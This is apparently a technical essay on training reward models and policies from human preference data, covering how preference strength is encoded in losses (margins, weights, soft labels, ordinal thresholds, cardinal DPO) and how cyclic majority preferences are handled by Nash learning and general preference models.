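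Harsanyi thought people could compare utility between individuals, if imperfectly. For example, someone giving away a spare concert ticket might ask which friend would enjoy it most. In his account, a person's utility depends on their circumstances and on traits shaped by genes, upbringing and experience, through psychological laws that are the same for everyone. We know these laws poorly and will make mistakes, especially about people from other cultures, but he insists that these mistakes don't make the comparisons meaningless. He also distinguishes comparing gains and losses, which is needed to maximize total utility, from comparing how well off people are, which is needed to help the worst-off person. Preference labels concern the difference between two answers, so averaging them requires only comparing gains and losses.

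In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends a more concrete unit, the smallest increase in happiness a person can perceive. Bradley-Terry scores are similar in that they measure differences between answers by how reliably people detect them. A weakness of both measures is that a person who notices finer differences would count for more.

The alternative is to let people vote, without comparing their well-being. In *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Amartya Sen (1999) argues that this leaves out what matters most when interests conflict, because votes give no direct way to make such comparisons. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no rule for combining individual rankings meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Sen adds that giving each person a cardinal utility doesn't remove the impossibility if nobody can compare utilities between people. Comparisons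 of who is better off do remove it, even if they don't show by how much. By this reasoning, adding "significantly better" to every label isn't enough to settle conflicts between annotators. Someone also has to decide how one annotator's "significantly" compares with another's.

### Equal spread and unequal stakes

Whitfill and Slocum make annotators comparable by dividing each annotator's values by their standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread. Suppose two annotators judge two pairs of recipes, and positive values favor the left recipe. The left recipe has an allergy warning in the first pair, and the right one does in the second. One annotator has a serious allergy, and the other finds the warnings slightly annoying.

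| | Annotator with an allergy | Annotator without | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair, as stated | +10 | −1 | +9 |
| Second pair, as stated | −10 | +1 | −9 |
| First pair, divided by own spread | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Second pair, divided by own spread | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The standard deviations are 10 and 1, so dividing by them gives both annotators the same influence, and the two recipes in each pair tie. If a third annotator shared the mild annoyance, the recipe without the warning would win in both pairs.

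The division would be right if the first annotator had no allergy and simply liked writing large numbers. It would also be right if that person were ten times as rich and valued a dollar at a tenth as much. The numbers are the same in all these cases, so no formula applied to them can distinguish a habit of writing large numbers, or greater wealth, from a real difference in stakes. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* warns that standardizing each annotator's scores may fail because the scores may not follow a bell curve, but the problem here would remain even if they did.

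Whitfill and Slocum justify the division with their result that multiplying a utility function by a constant changes nothing. That result holds for one evaluator's whole utility function, but multiplying several people's utilities by different constants before pooling them changes whose preferences prevail. The division is easier to defend if annotators are stand-ins for a single developer, as Whitfill and Slocum treat them, because the differences in scale are then a nuisance.

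Shared reference points help somewhat. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* suggests that in machine translation, showing everyone one correct and one incorrect translation might fix both ends of the scale. Part of CardinalPrefs similarly measures everything against one agreed reference improvement. Both methods depend on people caring equally about the reference.

But a rough answer to that question is often enough. Sen (1970) observes in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* that earlier writers had considered only full comparability or none at all. He later gives the example of Nero, whose gain from the burning of Rome was surely smaller than the other Romans' combined losses, even if nobody can put exact figures on either. The same reasoning applies to the students. Suppose each group values the grant information in units of one corrected spelling mistake, and the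 poorer fifth report a gain of 10 while the rest report a loss of 1. Among 100 students, the gains total 200 and the losses total 80. Mentioning the grant is the better policy unless a corrected spelling mistake matters more than two and a half times as much to the richer students as to the poorer ones.

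## Training methods that use preference strength

The standard Bradley-Terry loss ignores how strongly an annotator prefers one answer, so a developer who has that information needs a different loss to use it. For each label, the gradient with respect to each answer's score has magnitude $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the preferred answer's score minus the other's. At the same $\Delta$, a preference based on a typo therefore pushes the scores apart as strongly as one based on a wrong drug dose.

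### Demanding a larger lead

Meta's developers subtracted a margin $m$ from the lead inside the loss, as they describe in *Llama 2* (2023):

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

The margin depends on the annotator's own grade of preference strength. With $m=3$, training pushes the two scores apart as strongly when the preferred answer already leads by 3 as it would with no margin when the scores are equal, so the preferred answer ends up further ahead. The developers tried small margins (1, ⅔, ⅓ and 0 for the four grades) and large ones (3, 2, 1 and 0), and measured how often the reward model picked the better answer in held-out comparisons.

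| Annotator's grade | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| Average | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The gain is only half a percentage point, and most of it comes from pairs the model already ranked fairly well. The margins also pushed the scores towards two extremes, which the developers warn can disrupt reinforcement learning. This follows from the loss. Suppose 80 in 100 annotators prefer answer A, and all 100 grade their choice "significantly better". Without a margin, A's best-fitting score lead is 1.39, which reproduces the 80/20 split. With a margin of 3, it is 4.10, which corresponds to a 98/2 split under the Bradley-Terry formula. Unless the developer also raises β, the policy moves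 further towards the majority's choice.

Meta's developers dropped the margin for Llama 3 because they saw "diminishing improvements after data scaling", according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). They still collected four grades of preference strength, but used them as a filter, so reward modeling and DPO trained only on pairs marked "significantly better" or "better". Such a filter can reverse the majority preference in a divided population. In the recipe example, if each judgment is a separate training example, the filter removes the eighty mild judgments against the allergy warning and leaves only the twenty strong ones for it.

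The same idea works without a separate reward model. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset from the lead in the DPO loss, so that the policy has to favor the winning answer by more when the preference is stronger. Their example of a strong preference is one against an answer with toxic content. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, gives the offset as

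$$\Delta_r = \alpha\, f\big(\mathrm{score}(x,y_w) - \mathrm{score}(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $f$ is an increasing function and $\alpha$ sets the size of the offset. The right $\alpha$ depends on β. At β = 0.1, a lead of 1 requires the policy to multiply the odds of the winning answer over the losing one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, compared with the reference policy. Amini and colleagues report that their method beats DPO by a significant amount, especially when preference pairs are scarce.

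The offset's usefulness depends on where the scores come from. Whitfill and Slocum write that the method takes them from a reward model trained on ordinal feedback. Such a model infers its score gaps from how often people chose each answer, so the offset cannot distinguish the wrong dose from the typo any better than the labels could. It may still help a policy learn from few pairs, because the reward model applies patterns learned from other comparisons. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) also avoids the cost of human grades by setting the margin from the reward model's confidence.

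Adaptive preference scaling infers preference strength from how well the reward model fits each pair. Each pair gets its own scale $\tau$, which training adjusts between two limits, and the loss becomes $-\tau \log\sigma(\Delta/\tau) - c\tau$, where $\Delta$ is the preferred response's lead in score and $c$ is a constant. For a given lead, the best $\tau$ is proportional to it. A large $\tau$ makes training keep pushing the scores apart for longer, so clear preferences end up with wide score gaps and ambiguous ones with narrow gaps. This makes the reward model more flexible, but "clear" here means easy for the model to fit. A pair that differs by an obvious typo would get a large scale, while one that differs by a dose error annotators often miss would get a small one.

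### Counting strong preferences more than once

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, put the strength outside the logarithm:

$$\mathcal{L} = -m \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $m$ again comes from human grades and is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". A "much better" label has the same effect as three copies of a "slightly better" label.

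The difference from a margin appears when annotators disagree. The table gives the best-fitting lead of the recipe without the warning when 80 annotators prefer it at strength 1 and 20 prefer the version with the warning at strength 1, 3 or 10.

| Loss | Dissenters' strength 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Margin | 2.15 | 2.11 | 2.10 |
| Weighted by strength | 1.39 | 0.29 | −0.92 |

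The margin loss hardly responds to the dissenters, because no label can push with a force greater than 1. At a lead of zero, every label pushes with a force of at least 0.5, so a minority of less than a third can never win, however strong its preferences are. The weighted loss has no such limit. With two answers, it favors the one whose supporters have the greater total strength, so the warning wins once the dissenters' strength passes 4. That is the right result for a developer who wants to maximize average utility and trusts that annotators' grades are comparable.

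Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with each loss and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons. The ordinary and margin losses both scored 91.5, and the weighted loss scored 92.7. When training started from a model that had already learned to predict helpfulness ratings, the ordinary, margin and weighted losses scored 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7. The weighted loss's lead was small both times, and without the earlier helpfulness training it scored lower than the ordinary loss on reasoning. RewardBench only checks which answer the model scores higher, so these results don't show that the gaps between the model's scores match the strength of people's preferences.

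This experiment also couldn't show how the weighted loss handles a strong minority, because the data contained none. Three to five annotators graded most pairs from −3 to 3, with no option for a tie. The researchers kept the three most similar grades for each pair and used their rounded average as the preference strength. They removed pairs whose three grades lay more than two steps apart or whose rounded average was zero. Three grades within two steps of each other can favor different answers only if they are all −1 or 1, and in that case their average rounds to zero. So in every remaining pair, the three grades favored the same answer. If one annotator with an allergy strongly disagreed with four others, the procedure dropped that grade before training.

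### Learning where "slightly better" ends

Margins and weights both require the developer to put a number on each grade. So do soft labels, which treat a grade as the probability $p$ that the chosen answer is really better:

$$\mathcal{L} = -p \log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$$

Afsharrad and colleagues give 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 as typical soft labels for four grades of preference strength. The best-fitting leads are then 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. Unlike a margin, a soft label sets a target for the lead, and training reduces the lead if it exceeds that target. The target depends on the label the developer chooses, so using 0.99 for the top grade would raise its target from 2.94 to 4.60.

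Afsharrad and colleagues avoid this choice by estimating the boundaries between grades, or thresholds, from the data, a method called ordinal regression. If $s$ is the gap between two answers, the probability that an annotator reports a grade lying between thresholds $\zeta_{\text{low}}$ and $\zeta_{\text{high}}$ is

$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(\zeta_{\text{high}} - s) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{low}} - s)$$

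Suppose the learned thresholds for "slightly better", "better" and "much better" are 0.5, 2 and 4, mirrored on the negative side. For a score gap of 3, the model assigns a probability of 46% to "better", 27% to "much better", 19% to "slightly better", 5% to a tie and 3% to any preference for the other answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the grade the annotator chose, and training adjusts the scores and thresholds together.

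Training also needs a penalty on large thresholds. If every gap already lies in the right interval, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number greater than 1 raises the predicted probability of the observed labels and lowers the loss. Without the penalty, the scores and thresholds would grow without limit.

The researchers trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 and tested them on the RewardBench and RM-Bench benchmarks, which gives twelve comparisons. The version with mirrored thresholds came first in seven, the weighted loss in two, and margins and soft labels in one each. Another version of ordinal regression, which penalizes gaps on the wrong side of each threshold, came first in the remaining one. Mirrored thresholds averaged 71.1% across all twelve, the weighted loss 69.4%, margins 69.1% and soft labels 66.8%. Learned thresholds therefore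 seem to help, but not reliably. With the Zephyr model trained on HelpSteer2, for example, soft labels beat them on RewardBench by 80.7% to 76.8%.

These twelve comparisons leave out the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. In a separate test on RewardBench, a model trained with that loss made 433 errors, while the ordinal model with mirrored thresholds made 282. When the ordinary model was wrong, it scored the worse answer 3.83 higher on average, compared with 0.50 for the ordinal model. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that the ordinal model is wrong mainly on ambiguous pairs. Some of the drop from 3.83 to 0.50 may come from the penalty, though, because keeping the thresholds small also shrinks the scale of the scores. A fairer measure would divide each model's gaps on wrong answers by its own typical gap.

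Ordinal regression can also predict the grade itself. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, it predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time, although the paper's introduction puts the second figure at about 85%. The researchers also trained models with the other losses and fitted thresholds to their scores afterwards, and the best of these came within one grade 48.7% of the time. In the full dataset, as Wang and colleagues describe it, about 22% of pairs have an overall grade of zero and 33% a slight preference. If the test pairs are similar, always predicting a tie would do better than those models, coming within one grade about 55% of the time. Ordinal regression clearly learns something about strength, but its lead over the other losses is largely due to their poorly fitted thresholds.

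In another test, the researchers moved labels up or down by one grade. Even with every label moved, the RewardBench score stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. They take this as evidence of robustness. It also suggests that a test of ranking barely measures the information that preference strength is supposed to add.

### Matching the stated value

Whitfill and Slocum designed cardinal DPO for the payments in their CardinalPrefs dataset. If $w$ is the amount an annotator would pay to get the better answer, the loss for the pair is

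$$\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - w\right)^2$$

The first two terms together give the lead from ordinary DPO. Training raises the lead when it is below the payment and lowers it when it is above. An earlier method, REBEL, uses the same squared loss but takes the preference strengths from a reward model instead of a person.

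When annotators disagree, minimizing squared error fits the average of the preference strengths they state. In the recipe example, the version without the warning would lead by 0.6 if the dissenters' strength were 1, lead by 0.2 if it were 3, and trail by 1.2 if it were 10. This method therefore fits average utility directly, if the stated values measure utility in a common unit.

The payment also affects the push on a pair from the start of training. At a lead of zero, ordinary DPO pushes equally on every pair. Cardinal DPO pushes 49 times harder on the pair whose better answer, the list of data structures, was worth 6.34 than on the pair whose better answer, the more formal account of the nuclear family, was worth 0.13. If an annotator carelessly adds a zero to a payment, the push on that pair becomes ten times as strong.

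Whitfill and Slocum tested the method in three experiments. The first is the comparison described earlier, between two models that differed on three prompts. Cardinal DPO picked the preferred model in 90.3% of cases (standard error 1.5 percentage points) and DPO in 83.3% (1.9 points). This experiment used real judgments but hardly any training, because the methods adjusted only one number, the share of each model in a mixture.

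The second experiment used full training but simulated the annotators' judgments with a reward model, which scored a large set of answer pairs. Cardinal DPO used the exact difference between the two scores in each pair, while DPO used only which score was higher. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with each method, then scored its answers with the same reward model. Cardinal DPO improved the average score 50% more than DPO did, and its improvement after 2,000 training steps was larger than DPO's after 14,000. The researchers infer that cardinal feedback would be worth collecting even if a developer could afford only a tenth as much of it. That inference assumes labels as precise as the simulated ones, which had no noise, whereas real payments vary with mood, wording and habit.

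The third experiment used the same training procedure with the real payments. Except in the last row, the percentages show how often each model favored the annotators' preferred answer on held-out pairs.

| Measure | DPO | Cardinal DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
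| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged which pairs were important and which differed in substance. As the theory predicts, Cardinal DPO gets no more pairs right overall, but does better on the more important pairs and worse on those that differ in style. The loss on style isn't necessarily a fault, since the method is meant to give up less valuable improvements for more valuable ones.

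The evidence is thin, however. Both models score close to chance on the full set, so neither learned much from the data. The two style percentages are exactly six ninths and five ninths, which would fit a sample as small as nine pairs. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so the rise from 3.8% to 5.9% amounts to about ten extra wins, and both models lost to GPT-4 more than nine times in ten. These results don't show how the method would affect a large, well-trained model. They do support the narrower claim that payments redirect training towards the pairs people say they care about.

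### Agreement as a substitute for strength

Some methods measure the strength of a preference by how many people share it. Padmakumar and colleagues had Llama 3 70B judge each pair ten times, with some randomness in its answers, and set the margin by how lopsided the votes were. A 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1, an 8–2 vote gives 0.6 and a tie gives 0. They describe this as the strength of preference "of the group as a whole".

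Agreement within a group is a poor guide to how much any member cares. If everyone spots a typo but only 80% of people spot a wrong dose, the typo gets the larger margin. Agreement is better suited to predicting how many people would choose each answer, and Padmakumar and colleagues tested their method on this. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and people's estimates of public opinion rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on prompts with several good answers and stayed at 0.80 on prompts with a single correct answer. The test was small, and the correlation fell slightly on two of its six datasets.

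The researchers also acknowledge that ten answers from one language model may not be a good substitute for ten people. Another weakness is that their formula ignores which answer the votes favored. If the human annotator chose A and all ten simulated votes went to B, the margin is still 1, so training pushes harder for A even though this is the kind of label most likely to be a mistake.

*FGD-Align* (Pan, Yu and colleagues) combines human grades and agreement into one number, used as the soft label in a DPO loss. When answers A and B are compared, "A clearly better" counts as 0.9, "A slightly better" as 0.7, a tie as 0.5, and the corresponding grades for B as 0.3 and 0.1. If four annotators all find A slightly better, the average is 0.7. It is also 0.7 if three find A clearly better and one finds B clearly better. In both cases the loss is lowest when A's implicit reward leads B's by 0.85,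 even though the first group agrees on a mild preference and the second includes someone whom the majority's answer would serve badly.

Pan and colleagues give less weight to annotators who are far from the consensus, and none in extreme cases, while giving more weight to criteria on which people agree. This guards against careless annotators, but it also reduces the influence of a lone annotator who strongly disagrees, which is in tension with their aim of preserving minority views. When annotators disagree sharply about a pair, Pan and colleagues want the model to favor neither answer. A developer who cared about average utility would first ask which side had more at stake.

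### Near-certain preferences

A reward model can also predict a strong preference between two answers that nobody has compared. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds of A beating C are the odds of A beating B times the odds of B beating C. Suppose B is a bad answer that beats C 1% of the time. If A beats B 99% of the time, the odds of A beating C are 99 × 1/99 = 1, and the model predicts that A beats C 50% of the time. If A beats B 99.9% of the time, an increase of less than one percentage point, the odds are 999 × 1/99, or about 10 to 1, and the model predicts that A beats C 91% of the time.

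For small changes, the predicted rate $p_{AC}$ responds to the rate $p_{AB}$ as follows:

$$\frac{\partial p_{AC}}{\partial p_{AB}} = \frac{p_{AC}(1-p_{AC})}{p_{AB}(1-p_{AB})}$$

Suppose A and C are evenly matched, and B's chance of beating C is fixed. A small change in the probability that A beats B then changes the predicted probability that A beats C by about the same amount if A beats B 60% of the time, about 25 times as much at 99%, and about 250 times as much at 99.9%. This is because the logistic curve is nearly flat at its ends, so a tiny difference in probability there corresponds to a large difference in score.

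No ordinary dataset can measure such tiny differences. With 100 labels comparing A and B, the vote would be unanimous 90% of the time if the true preference rate were 99.9%, and 37% of the time if it were 99%. Random label errors matter too, because if annotators click the wrong button once in every hundred labels, the prediction for A against C falls from 91% to about 65%.

Developers create comparisons like these when they pair good answers with deliberately bad ones, as NVIDIA did for some of its training data. The bad answer loses almost every time, so these pairs teach the model to avoid it but hardly show which of two good answers is better. Margins make the problem worse by pushing leads further into the flat part of the curve. A soft label of 0.95 keeps the target lead at 2.94, where the sensitivity is about 5. Squared error also avoids the problem, because the lead depends on the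 stated values and not on whether one annotator in a thousand disagrees, but a single exaggerated value can then distort the lead to a similar degree. Comparing A with C directly is more informative than either remedy. If the two are evenly matched, 100 labels give A's win rate against C with a standard error of 5 percentage points, however often either of them beats B.

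## When preferences form a cycle

A reward model gives each response a single score, so it can't represent a preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. One person can have such a cycle, and a group's majority votes can form one even if each member's preferences are consistent.

### One annotator, several criteria

An annotator who weighs several qualities can have preferences that form a cycle without making a mistake. This can happen when the annotator compares pairs of answers on accuracy, clarity and brevity, and picks whichever answer is better on more of them.

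| Answer | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and brevity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity.

The psychologist Amos Tversky produced cycles in another way in 1969. He offered people a series of gambles, each with a slightly higher chance of winning and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. Some participants chose the larger prize when comparing neighboring gambles, whose chances looked almost the same, but chose the better chance when comparing the first and last gambles. An annotator could do the same with a series of drafts, each slightly longer and slightly more accurate than the one before.

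Regenwetter and colleagues later replied that much of this apparent intransitivity is random variation. A person's ranking may be consistent at every moment but change over time, so choices collected at different times can form a cycle. This explanation can be tested. If it holds, the rates at which a person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A can't add up to more than 200%, because any one ranking agrees with at most two of those choices. Rates of 60%, 65% and 60% look like a cycle but total only 185%, so they don't show that the person ever held a cyclic preference. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly suggests that cycles in language models' choices may come from mixing several coherent orderings.

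### Consistent people, circular majorities

A group of people can behave like one person who keeps changing rankings. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with the Condorcet paradox in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. A third of the population ranks three answers in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A.

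Each answer wins one comparison by 2 to 1 and loses the other by 2 to 1, so all three have an average win rate of 50%. A Bradley-Terry model matches average win rates, so it gives the answers equal scores and predicts an even split on every pair. Collecting more labels doesn't change this, and the fitted model is the same as it would be if annotators chose at random.

The model also fits poorly when the majorities differ in size. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 80%. B and C both have an average win rate of 55% and A has 40%, so the model gives B and C the same score, 0.41 above A's.

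| Comparison | Annotators who choose the first answer | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 40% |
| B or C | 70% | 50% |
| C or A | 80% | 60% |

Every prediction is 20 points too low. These three rates add up to 210%, but a mixture of consistent rankings can produce a total of at most 200%. If everyone judged all three pairs, at least one person in ten must have had cyclic preferences.

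Replacing the logistic curve with another function doesn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues prove that, if no pair is tied, scores can order every pair as the majority does exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle. Checking sets of three is enough, because any longer cycle includes three items that form a cycle themselves. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D do.

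### Training as a game

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the single score with a preference model, which takes two answers together and predicts how likely a randomly chosen person is to prefer the first. This model can represent a cycle, because its predictions for A against B and B against C don't determine its prediction for A against C. But a cycle has no best answer, so training needs a different goal.

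Their method, NLHF, treats training as a game between two policies. Both answer the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that people prefer its answer. The aim is to find

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that an answer from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$. The solution does as well as possible against its most dangerous opponent, which means that it wins at least half the time against everyone. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that such a policy exists if policies can randomize. When both players use it, neither gains by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

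In the 60/70/80 example, any policy that always gives the same answer loses to another one. The solution gives A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6. An opponent who always plays A ties with A, beats B 60% of the time and beats C 20% of the time, so it wins

$$\tfrac13 \times 50\% + \tfrac12 \times 60\% + \tfrac16 \times 20\% = 50\%$$

Always playing B or always playing C also wins 50%. In a cycle of three, each answer's probability is proportional to how far the split between the other two is from even. B against C is 20 points from even, C against A is 30 and A against B is 10, so the probabilities of A, B and C are in the ratio 2 : 3 : 1.

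Voting theorists call this solution a maximal lottery, a random choice among options that no other random choice beats. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also uses the name "von Neumann winner". If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it. Paraphrases distort a Borda count but not the lottery. If five copies of C were added, the six would share C's one-sixth probability, and the probabilities of A and B wouldn't change. Munos and colleagues add that a preference model's prediction for a pair doesn't depend on which other answers were in the data, although a real model will still predict badly on kinds of pairs it has rarely seen.

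In practice, developers keep the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains that the game then has a single equilibrium, which satisfies

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi)/\beta}$$

This is the RLHF solution, except that the answer's win rate against the policy itself replaces its score. The methods give the following results for the 60/70/80 example when the three answers are equally probable under the reference policy.

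| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, β = 0.1 | 0.9% | 49.6% | 49.6% |
| NLHF, β = 0.1 | 24% | 48% | 28% |
| NLHF, no penalty | 33% | 50% | 17% |

RLHF almost drops A because A's average win rate is low, while NLHF keeps A because it beats B, the most frequent answer. Part of the gap between the first two rows comes from scale. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the same β keeps NLHF closer to the reference policy.

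### How likely is a cycle?

People can rank three answers in six ways. Liu and colleagues randomly drew the share of people who hold each ranking and found a cycle in about 6% of cases. Ten answers contain 120 sets of three, each of which could form a cycle. Liu and colleagues also prove that if there are at least three annotators and they all rank answers at random, the probability of having no cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of answers grows.

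Liu and colleagues extend this to a less artificial case, the Luce model. Each answer has a positive weight, and an annotator builds a ranking from the top down, choosing the next answer with probability proportional to its weight. Cycles again become almost certain if the weights stay within fixed bounds. They conclude that reward-based methods can't fully capture human preferences.

That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports. In the Luce model, an annotator ranks answer $i$ above answer $j$ with probability $\lambda_i/(\lambda_i+\lambda_j)$, where $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$ are the answers' weights. This is the Bradley-Terry formula, so the logarithms of the weights are a perfect reward model for the population. The cycles arise because the majority in a panel of three or five people often differs from the population's majority when the two answers are close, or because equal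 weights make every pair an exact tie. A reward model can therefore ignore these cycles and still be accurate. Evidence of cycles in a large population has to come from data, and Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard that found them in the real world.

They also show that, if no pair is tied, NLHF settles on one answer exactly when there is a Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner can exist even when three answers form a cycle, because a fourth may beat all three. Under the Luce model with three annotators, the chance of a Condorcet winner among $n$ answers falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so quadrupling the number of answers roughly halves it. For larger panels, the decline approaches $1/n$.

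Liu and colleagues infer that NLHF will usually give varied answers and so preserve minority preferences. The small panels weaken this inference too. Varied answers can also fail to represent minorities, because a language model can word one opinion in thousands of ways. If annotators are split over the wordings, there may be no Condorcet winner, and NLHF may mix many versions of the same view.

Munos and colleagues make a related case for NLHF, using three nearly equal groups whose preferences form a cycle. A tiny change in the groups' sizes changes which answer scores highest, so a policy that simply maximized the score would switch from one answer to another, while the NLHF solution would hardly change. The difference between the methods is smaller when RLHF includes its usual KL penalty. If one group is one percentage point smaller than a third and the other two make up the difference,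 the Bradley-Terry scores are only 0.01 apart. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, RLHF gives the three answers 37%, 33% and 30% of the time.

### Learning by self-play

A policy can be trained towards the equilibrium by playing against itself, but a cycle may keep it from settling. When the policy mostly gives A, C wins, so training shifts it towards C, then towards B, then back to A. The average of the policies over training can approach the equilibrium while the latest policy keeps circling. Munos and colleagues dampen this circling in their algorithm, Nash-MD, by making the opponent a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. They prove that the latest policy converges if it stores a separate probability for every answer, which a language model doesn't do.

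Munos and colleagues tested several versions on summarizing text, using the language model PaLM 2 Large, rather than people, to judge the final summaries. It preferred summaries from the best Nash-MD version to those from an RLHF model 59.8% of the time. Plain self-play won 48.9% of comparisons against the same RLHF model, and a version trained only to beat the fixed reference policy won 14.8%. The researchers say these results don't show that NLHF is better than RLHF, because they hadn't tuned the settings carefully and the two methods relied on different learned models.

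Their results contain small cycles. PaLM 2 preferred RLHF to self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play to a version that averages past policies 51.2% of the time, and that version to RLHF 51.0% of the time. Margins this narrow could easily be chance, so a cycle among a few close comparisons is weak evidence of cyclic preferences.

### Preference models that can represent cycles

A preference model that reads answers in pairs needs a number of evaluations that grows with the square of the number of answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, avoid this by turning each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding. In the simplest version the list has two numbers, which define an arrow in a plane, and the log-odds of answer $i$ beating answer $j$ are

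$$s(i \succ j) = v_{i1}v_{j2} - v_{i2}v_{j1} = |v_i||v_j|\sin(\theta_j - \theta_i)$$

where $\theta$ is the direction of each arrow, measured counterclockwise. An answer beats those that lie up to half a turn ahead of it. Three arrows of length 0.89, spaced 120° apart, reproduce the Condorcet paradox exactly, with each answer beating the next by 2 to 1. If every arrow's second number is the same, the formula reduces to a difference between scores and the model becomes Bradley-Terry. With enough dimensions, it can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences.

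To test this, the researchers built cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Each cycle compared three answers, using a different quality to decide each comparison. Their model predicted 100% of these choices, while Bradley-Terry models predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%. No set of scores can get more than two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so Bradley-Terry models could reach at most 67%. The experiment shows that the new model can learn a cycle, but not that people have cyclic preferences, because the researchers constructed the cycles themselves.

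*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) found that the two-dimensional version failed to learn a cycle when a fourth answer that beats all three members was added. It failed because the fourth answer can beat the others only if their arrows all lie within half a turn of its own, and arrows that close together can't form a cycle. The paper's own model, which separates the transitive part of the preferences from the cyclic part, learned both.

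On RewardBench, the general model from *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* raised accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with an 8-billion-parameter one. These results slightly overstate the improvement because they use whichever of four embedding sizes scored best on RewardBench itself. The benchmark doesn't test for cycles, so the gains may come from the model's greater flexibility rather than its ability to represent cyclic preferences.

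The researchers then used both kinds of model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by self-play. One method, SPPO, generates several answers to each prompt, estimates each answer's win rate against the others and makes the frequent winners more probable. The paper's variant, GPO, replaces win rates with log-odds. The table gives the percentage win rates after three rounds against GPT-4-turbo, which was also the judge. The length-controlled rate corrects for the judge's bias towards longer answers.

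| Method and size of preference model | Wins, Bradley-Terry | Wins, general model | Length-controlled, Bradley-Terry | Length-controlled, general model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO, 2 billion | 42.1 | 45.6 | 40.0 | 36.1 |
| GPO, 2 billion | 44.2 | 48.3 | 42.2 | 37.7 |
| SPPO, 8 billion | 40.9 | 41.6 | 42.6 | 39.5 |
| GPO, 8 billion | 38.6 | 41.5 | 40.4 | 39.0 |

In every comparison, the general model has a higher raw win rate but a lower length-controlled win rate. Its policies wrote answers 17% to 65% longer, which probably explains much of its apparent advantage. Self-play helped a lot, since the Llama model started at about 23% on both measures. But it helped just as much with a Bradley-Terry model, which contains no cycles, so handling cycles can't be the main reason for the improvement.

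### Do people's judgments of answers form cycles?

Researchers often motivate these methods with older work on choice. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025), for example, cites a 1954 paper by May for the claim that human preferences aren't always transitive. I found no direct measurement of how often people's judgments of model answers form cycles, though one may exist.

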